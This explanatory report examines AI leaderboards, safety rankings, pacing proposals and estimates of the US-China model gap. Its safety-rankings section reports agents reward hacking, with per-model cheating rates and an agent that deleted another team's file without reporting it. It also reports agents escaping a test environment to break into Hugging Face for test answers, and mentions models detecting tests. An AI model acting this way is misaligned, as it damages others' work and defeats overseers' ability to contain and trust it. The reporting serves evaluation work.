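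Contrary Research's profile of Arena describes the company's philosophy as neutral and science-driven. Arena has a strong commercial reason to be fair, since customers wouldn't pay for evaluations from a site that readers had stopped trusting. Its reliance on visitors' votes also limits how much it could favor a customer. But Arena's operators decide how many private versions a developer may test and how often each model appears, and Singh and colleagues criticized those decisions.

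Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that Scale AI had launched a ranking based on votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries. The wider range of voters may be an improvement on Arena, which mostly attracts technology enthusiasts. But Scale has much the same problem as Arena, because it sells training data to AI developers that want to do well in rankings.

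### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by declaring a "code red", an order to drop less important work and concentrate on one goal. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes the leaked memo, which said OpenAI would put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. Altman also promised a new model for the following week, which he said beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

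Altman wrote in the memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. To get there, Altman wanted OpenAI to use more of the signals it gets from users and to make its models more personable.

Gemini 3's rank probably wasn't the main reason for the code red. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) reported that Gemini had already grown from 450 million to 650 million monthly users. The higher figure was for October, so Gemini 3's rank in November can't explain that growth. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but Goldman notes that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep its subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors. OpenAI also delayed advertising, which would have been a new source of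 income. This suggests that it was more worried about losing users than about its revenue that winter. Gemini 3's benchmark results could have served as an early warning that more users would leave.

Google declared its own code red in 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Arena didn't open until the following year, so a popular product can cause this kind of alarm without a leaderboard.

On the day of the GPT-5.2 launch, Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, Deccan Chronicle reported. He had an obvious interest in playing down the threat, but OpenAI also expected to end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

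Accounts differ on whether the code red brought GPT-5.2 forward. The journalist Tom Warren wrote that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it to the 9th because of pressure from competitors (reposted in techyes, *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason it came out that week.

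These accounts are compatible. On 1 December the model could already beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, so the code red can't have produced it. Competition brought the launch forward by two or three weeks at most. An earlier launch leaves less time for final testing, including safety testing, though *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* notes that OpenAI's executives denied rushing.

OpenAI's "code red" was also less dramatic than it sounds. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Bloomberg that OpenAI had used the label before, whenever it wanted everyone to focus on one topic (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

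Regaining first place did not solve OpenAI's commercial problems. GPT-5.2 Pro put the company back on top of Epoch's index, where it stayed until June 2026. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year, after Anthropic gained customers in programming and business. ChatGPT had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

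Arena's ranking matched those sales better, since Anthropic was first there in March and April. That could be a coincidence, because a business buying a programming tool has little reason to choose it by a ranking of everyday chat, and will often try several tools on its own work.

### xAI's place on a coding leaderboard

xAI reportedly targeted leaderboard rank itself. According to AI CERTs' summary of a July 2025 Business Insider story, contractors worked on projects to improve Grok 3's place on a coding leaderboard. Outlier, a Scale AI platform, allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that visitors to that board asked for a website and voted for the better of two results.

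Critics called this "hillclimbing" and warned that it could fit the model to the test. LMArena's chief executive answered that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model. Both descriptions could be accurate. Practice on website requests might make a model better at building websites in general, or only at the kind of request that Arena's visitors make. The story is evidence of what xAI wanted from its contractors, but it doesn't establish that the work raised Grok's score or that any increase was undeserved.

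xAI did not gain a lasting lead in coding. On 9 January 2026, it held none of the first nine places on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard*, where Anthropic led by 30 points. xAI did better on the general text board, where MUFG listed versions of Grok 4.20 in fourth, seventh and ninth place in April. Many new models had come out since the previous summer, so these rankings are weak evidence of what the contractors achieved.

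The xAI case is clearer evidence than the code red that a company will pay to improve a particular rank. But xAI may not have wanted the rank for its own sake, since Anthropic was winning customers in the programming market and a high place on a coding leaderboard would have helped xAI's salespeople.

### Launches on the same day

Launch dates alone are weak evidence that rivals are reacting to each other, even when two launch on the same day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on 5 February 2026. Between January 2025 and 2 August 2026, OpenAI released 8 new best models, Anthropic 9 and Google 5, which makes 157 pairs of launches by different companies. If each company had chosen its dates at random from the roughly 413 weekdays in that period, the expected number of same-day pairs would be 157/413, or 0.38, and the chance of at least one would be about one in three.

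By the same reasoning, about two pairs would fall within three days of each other by chance. The companies also release many smaller models, which makes coincidences more common. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, dated its reports on two OpenAI models to the 17th and its report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon to the 18th. Dates this close can be a coincidence, even though they can easily look like deliberate competition. Launches within the same hour would be harder to explain by chance.

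A company can't build a competitive model in a day, so it can react this quickly only if it has one nearly ready. According to the report that techyes reposted, OpenAI often shifts its planned release dates because of development problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. Such accounts, from people who know the original schedule, are better evidence of strategic timing than release dates alone.

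### Companies that compete on other things

Arena has ranked Anthropic's models for years, often near the top, so TBPN Digest was wrong to claim in 2025 that the company stayed off the leaderboards entirely. TBPN Digest also said that Anthropic concentrated on programming and business, and being ranked doesn't show that a company is trying to raise its rank. Anthropic made gains with business customers in early 2026 while OpenAI led Epoch's index, which suggests that a company can do well without the highest general score.

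In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra. Each company probably gave up weeks in first place by doing so, which suggests that neither put rank above everything else.

A ranking by score can also leave out much of what companies compete on. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at a cost of about $12 per task. A year earlier, a score of 88 percent had cost roughly $4,500 per task, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. A leaderboard that lists only scores would show the gain of 2.5 points but not the fall in cost of more than 99 percent. The code red was also partly about qualities that such a leaderboard leaves out. Warren expected OpenAI to put less effort into flashy features and more into making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and easier to customize.

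### Rankings of safety

A ranking could also encourage companies to be careful, if ranking poorly lost them customers or embarrassed them. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The result that got the most attention was about reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

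*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table gives results for 8 of the 20 models. The results come from Gray Swan and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

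| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. Small differences between models may therefore depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be explained by that choice.

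The tracker is meant to help developers agree on common standards and businesses judge the risk of using a model. It may also give companies good publicity. Faisal's headline named OpenAI and Anthropic as the winners, as did Cawley's in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

It is too early to tell whether a poor place on this ranking changes a company's behavior. Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gray Swan's report on Neon came two weeks before the public launch, so Google wasn't responding to its place on the published list. OpenAI had a more urgent reason to reduce cheating. In July 2026, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test, InternetUA reports. If OpenAI tried harder to prevent cheating after that, the break-in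 is a likelier cause than the ranking, which didn't exist yet.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies rather than models. A panel of experts judges each company's policies and practices. In July 2025, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI got a C and xAI and Meta each got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. OpenAI had risen to a C+ by the December edition.

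That improvement is weak evidence that the index works. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had. Laws, customers and public scandals also push companies to publish such policies. The evidence would be stronger if companies with poor grades changed their safeguards soon afterwards, companies with good grades did not, and an independent test confirmed the difference.

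### Measuring capability in order to slow down

Some developers have proposed using measurements to restrain competition. In September 2026, Anthropic published three for outsiders to follow (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three measurements concern work inside the company, which public leaderboards can't show.

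In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use this measure to compare themselves and to set safety standards. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 to 50 percent.

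Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He also expected models to get better at detecting when they are being tested, which would make safety tests less reliable.

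OpenAI's figures made the proposal more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 models in the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from the 0.876 of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one.

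Companies can't directly compare their losses, however. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.33 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. The second model would look much closer to a limit, or past it, although it is no better.

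Companies try to score well on leaderboards to attract customers, but a limit on measured capability would give them a reason to look less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be high because it would fail to predict that letter. They still think that a limit on loss would be good as part of a larger set of rules, but that other ways of slowing development would be better.

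Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. His main objection to relying on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, includes these figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

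| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored more than 15 points apart. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss alone would not have distinguished between these models. Kaplan also objects that developers could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

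Anthropic wants to track AI's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, the company also plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators. These promises don't yet commit anyone to stop at a particular number.

Sharing also puts companies that are still competing at a disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage.

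Outside evaluators can reduce this problem because they can see confidential data without passing it to rivals, but their readers have to trust them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

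## Why measures of the gap between the United States and China disagree

In the spring of 2026, three organizations published very different figures for the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models. Stanford HAI wrote in its AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed" and the best American model led by 2.7 percent. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about 8 months behind the American frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial information company, put the gap in May at about 9 percent.

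These organizations used different tests and units, and they compared different models. Recalculating the figures from the published scores explains most of the disagreement.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena's text leaderboard as of March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of Dola-Seed's score.

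That division is a mistake because Arena's scale is arbitrary, and a score of zero does not mean an absence of ability. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If Arena's operators subtracted 1,000 points from every score, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the same 39-point gap would be 8.4 percent. If they added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6 percent.

The level of Arena's scale shifted in May 2025, when Arena made "style control", a correction for the style of answers, its default setting. Lambert and Brand had to add 59.2 points to all earlier scores to make them comparable with later ones. Stanford HAI also reported the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 percent in its highlights and 3.4 percent in the text, so it must have divided by the higher score in the first case and the lower score in the second. Neither percentage is right,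 though the difference between them is tiny.

By Arena's formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to the Chinese model about 56 percent of the time. This small advantage supports Stanford HAI's broader point that the large American lead of 2023 has gone. But "closed" is an odd description of the latest trend. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, and the gap grew to 39 points over the following year.

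A small gap on Arena can also hide a large one on difficult work. Suppose 80 percent of visitors' requests are so easy that two models answer them equally well, and the stronger model wins 80 percent of the votes on the rest. It then wins 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent of all votes, about what a 39-point lead implies.

### The same gap in November

By late November 2026, new models had replaced both models that Stanford HAI compared, but the gap was again 39 points. The table combines Stanford HAI's figures with the weekly summaries by IT之家.

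| Date of the board | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap | Chinese model's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | – |
| 13–19 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | Kimi K3, 1,486 | 21 | 9th |
| 27 July–2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 1,496 | 13 | 5th |
| 9–15 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | 39 | 20th |
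| 23–29 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 | 22nd |

The March and November gaps look comparable because both boards appear to have used the same settings. Stanford HAI exported its data with style control on. IT之家 does not name the setting, but style control had been Arena's default for more than a year. Claude Opus 4.6 also had 1,503 points in both Stanford HAI's data and IT之家's table for 16–22 November.

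The narrow gap at the start of August was partly luck. Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had just joined the board with 1,496 points, 13 behind Claude Fable 5. By November it had collected about 40,000 votes, its score had fallen to 1,484, and it was 20 points behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was by then 16 points behind Claude Fable 5. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon was 23 points above Claude Fable 5, which accounts for the rest of November's 39-point gap.

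A large drop in rank can exaggerate the gap between models. Between August and November, the highest rank held by a Chinese model fell from 5th to 22nd, but the model in 22nd place should still win about 44 percent of votes in a matchup with the leader.

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it used a simple version of item response theory. The chance that a model solves a task is:

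p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

CAISI and Arena both report scores on scales that look like chess ratings, where 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Success means solving a task on CAISI's scale and winning a vote on Arena's, so a gap of 39 points on one cannot be compared directly with a gap of 460 on the other.

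OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 therefore has a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, and a 61 percent chance when V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 11 and 18.

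| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
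| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

These percentages seem to imply a much smaller advantage because the 14-fold ratio applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5's odds are 3.5 and V4 Pro's are 0.8, a ratio of about 4.5. Suppose V4 Pro has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance on three tasks, an average of 50 percent. A model with 14 times the odds on each task has chances of about 43, 93 and 99.6 percent, an average of 79 percent. Its odds on the whole test are less than four times V4 Pro's.

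Mixing easy and hard tasks doesn't explain everything, though. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the ratio is only 1.5, so GPT-5.5's advantage was much larger on some kinds of work than on others, which a single ability score doesn't show.

To express the gap in months, CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and draws a straight line through each set. It found that the American line tended to reach each level of performance about 8 months before the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier, in August 2025.

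If V4 Pro and GPT-5 are equally capable, the American frontier rose by 460 points between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. An error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would then change the estimated lag by about two weeks, far less than the choice of benchmarks could.

CAISI also used a newer American model in its comparison than Stanford HAI did. OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April, the day V4 became available and several weeks after Stanford HAI collected its data. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in Stanford HAI's comparison, on CAISI's scale. That gap means about 3 times the odds, compared with 14 times for GPT-5.5.

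### Who chose the tests

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro were better than CAISI's. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about 2 months old. But in a passage Willison quotes from the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that the model was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

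American observers thought the lag was at the long end of this range or beyond it. *DeepSeek V4*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, says the lag felt longer than DeepSeek admitted. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, considers DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with an American lead of about 7 months and adds that the gap may be widening.

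CAISI has an interest in the result because it is part of the US government. V4 Pro also did worst on tests that CAISI had built or that outsiders can't inspect. The gaps average 35 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and 4 on the other six tests. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, from a university's collection. It also built PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in other programming languages.

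Because each domain has equal weight, these three of V4 Pro's nine tests make up half the total weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking test that V4 Pro took, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so each counts for a fifth. PortBench counts for a tenth, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth. The largest gap is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

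CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. If so, it can't have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. But a fixed set can still favour one side if its designers prefer the kinds of work in which their own country's companies specialize.

Several facts support CAISI's result. A model can't have learned the answers to a private test from the internet, and the mathematics tests were too easy to reveal much of a gap. V4 Pro was also 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation created. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on 5 of 7 benchmarks, a finding that an evaluator trying to make China look bad might have left out. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report and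 had a product to promote.

Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate for a mix of tasks that includes difficult, unfamiliar ones. It would be too long for school mathematics competitions, where the models were nearly equal.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's shrinking percentage

Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reported that the gap had reached 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. That model scored 81.1, and the best American model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is about 3 percent of either score.

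Unlike Stanford HAI's figure, this percentage is arithmetically sound, because a score of zero on LiveBench means no success, but it is still easy to misread. By the same scores, the Chinese model fell short on 18.9 percent of the benchmark and the American one on 16.6 percent, so the Chinese model made about 14 percent more mistakes. Someone who wants a model to work without supervision might care more about that figure.

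A percentage gap also tends to shrink as all models score higher on a test. Suppose the leader's odds of success are always twice the follower's. When the follower scores 50 percent, the leader scores 67, and the follower is 25 percent behind. When the follower scores 90, the leader scores 95, and the gap is 5 percent, although the leader's odds are still twice the follower's. If LiveBench scores rose during 2026, this effect would explain part of the fall from 15 to 3 percent.

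V4.1 Flash was further behind on other tests. On Arena's website-building board in mid-November, an updated version had 1,658 points, compared with 1,764 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released at about the same time as the original V4.1 Flash. That 106-point gap implies that voters would prefer GPT-6 Astra in about 65 percent of comparisons. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who wrote the October report, warned that such rankings change and that Chinese companies may struggle to earn money regardless of their scores.

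### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next assessment suggested a shorter lag. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts it about 6 months behind overall and 4 months behind in hacking, compared with 8 months for V4 Pro in April.

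GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored almost the same. CAISI gave both models eight of the same tests, and on seven of them their scores were within about 2 percentage points. The difference was larger on the hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 led 39% to 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to a model from December. If it had matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5 as well, the lag would have been 10 months.

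The change in benchmarks probably explains part of this difference. The July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been far behind, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI may have had good reasons for both changes, but they make the drop from 8 months to 6 a poor measure of how fast China was catching up.

Z.ai said GLM-5.2 was better at programming than Claude Opus 4.7 but not as good as Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for programming, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test. GLM-5.2 also fell short of the company's claim on a public test, SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent.

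Kimi K3 provides the sharpest contrast. Moonshot made it available on 16 July. Four days later, IT之家 reported that it had taken first place on Arena's board for building websites. On 23 July, the American and British governments published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), which placed Kimi K3 well below the best models at hacking. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
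|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Software flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |

Both results can be correct, because picking the better-looking of two websites doesn't test whether a model can break into a network. Kimi K3's rank also differed between Arena's own boards that week. It came first for websites but tenth for general programming questions, where it had only 798 votes and a margin of error of 22 points. By mid-November it had fallen to 22nd on the website board, where the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, was 9th.

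The government assessment is also limited because it estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model let the testers run only some of their tests. The result of the separate attack on the simulated network was consistent with their estimate.

The hacking tests probably overstate how much more a criminal could do with American models than with Chinese ones. To measure the most the American models could do, the testers switched off some safeguards that ordinary customers can't. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so an attacker may find a weaker model more useful than a stronger one that refuses to help.

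### Turning points into months

Epoch AI, a private research group, compared models from more than one developer and found that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of 7 months since 2023. It also estimated that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 index points and 4 months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models, so the two estimates largely concern the same companies.

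The same 8 points could just as well mean 7 or 8 months. Epoch AI found that the frontier advances 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about 7 months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than 8 months apart. The gap in months therefore depends on how an analyst matches the models, as well as on the gap in points.

Developers release models at intervals, so an earlier American model rarely has exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three solutions. An analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next frontier model above it, which underestimates the lag, or with the next one below, which overestimates it. The third option, which scaling01 prefers and CAISI uses, is to fit a smooth line to each side's models and compare the lines.

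The estimated lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, depends on which American model it is compared with. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 151.6 points. The leading American model just above that score was Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, with 153.5 points, which gives a lag of 5.0 months. The one just below was GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October, with 150.3 points, which gives a lag of 6.4 months. A straight line between those two scores reaches 151.6 in late October, which gives a lag of a little under 6 months.

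The score itself is also uncertain. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or about 9 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Some of this uncertainty probably applies to all recent models and so cancels out when they are compared, but a difference of one or two months between two estimates for a single model is still too small to interpret. An average over several years is more reliable but slower to show changes in the gap.

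The 5 points between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index in August equal a little over 4 months of progress at the usual rate, which is at the short end of the range of gaps since 2023. This estimate fits Kimi K3's strong position on Arena that summer but conflicts with its poor results at hacking, which counts for little in a broad index.

### Chinese rankings and Chinese experts

Chinese evaluators have also found American models ahead. SuperCLUE, a Chinese organization that describes itself as independent, scores models out of 100 on tasks in Chinese. In November 2024, it reported that Chinese models had been catching up since May 2023, until OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, widened the gap to 8.19 percent. This account of the report comes from *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

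The gap on SuperCLUE depended heavily on the task. In the humanities, OpenAI's best model scored 77.10 and the leading Chinese models 76.96, but foreign models were clearly ahead in difficult reasoning, programming and work with images, even though the tests were in Chinese. Among small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the Chinese ones scored 7.14 points higher on average. These scores are too old to describe the current gap, but they follow the same pattern as CAISI's results for V4 Pro, with near equality on familiar tasks and a wide gap on harder ones.

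Chinese experts assess the gap differently. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts it at two to three months, or about one generation of models. That is close to the two months CAISI estimated from DeepSeek's own benchmarks. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, says Chinese models are broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities and can be better in the Chinese language, but are weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools.

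Yu's view is better evidence than Zhang's because it matches the test results from both countries and goes against Yu's likely bias. It also suggests that the weaknesses CAISI found were not the result of choosing unfair tests. PortBench and the hacking puzzles require a model to use tools over many steps, and ARC-AGI-2 requires reasoning about unfamiliar patterns.

### Usage figures and a forecast

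China has a large lead when the gap is measured by how much people use each country's models. *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (宋, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In the last full week of November, the Chinese models on OpenRouter's list of the most used handled 165.9 trillion tokens, 11.9 times the 13.9 trillion handled by the American models on the list.

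That ratio covers only nine models, which handled about 180 trillion of the week's 252 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash alone handled 100 trillion. Across all models, China's lead could have been anywhere from less than 2 to 1, if American models handled all the remaining tokens, to 17 to 1, if Chinese models did.

The figures also reflect price more than ability. DeepSeek charges $0.60 for a million tokens of output from V4.1 Flash, while Anthropic charges $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's table. Developers can use the cheap model for bulk work and save the expensive one for difficult tasks. OpenRouter does not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so its users may differ from the companies' other customers.

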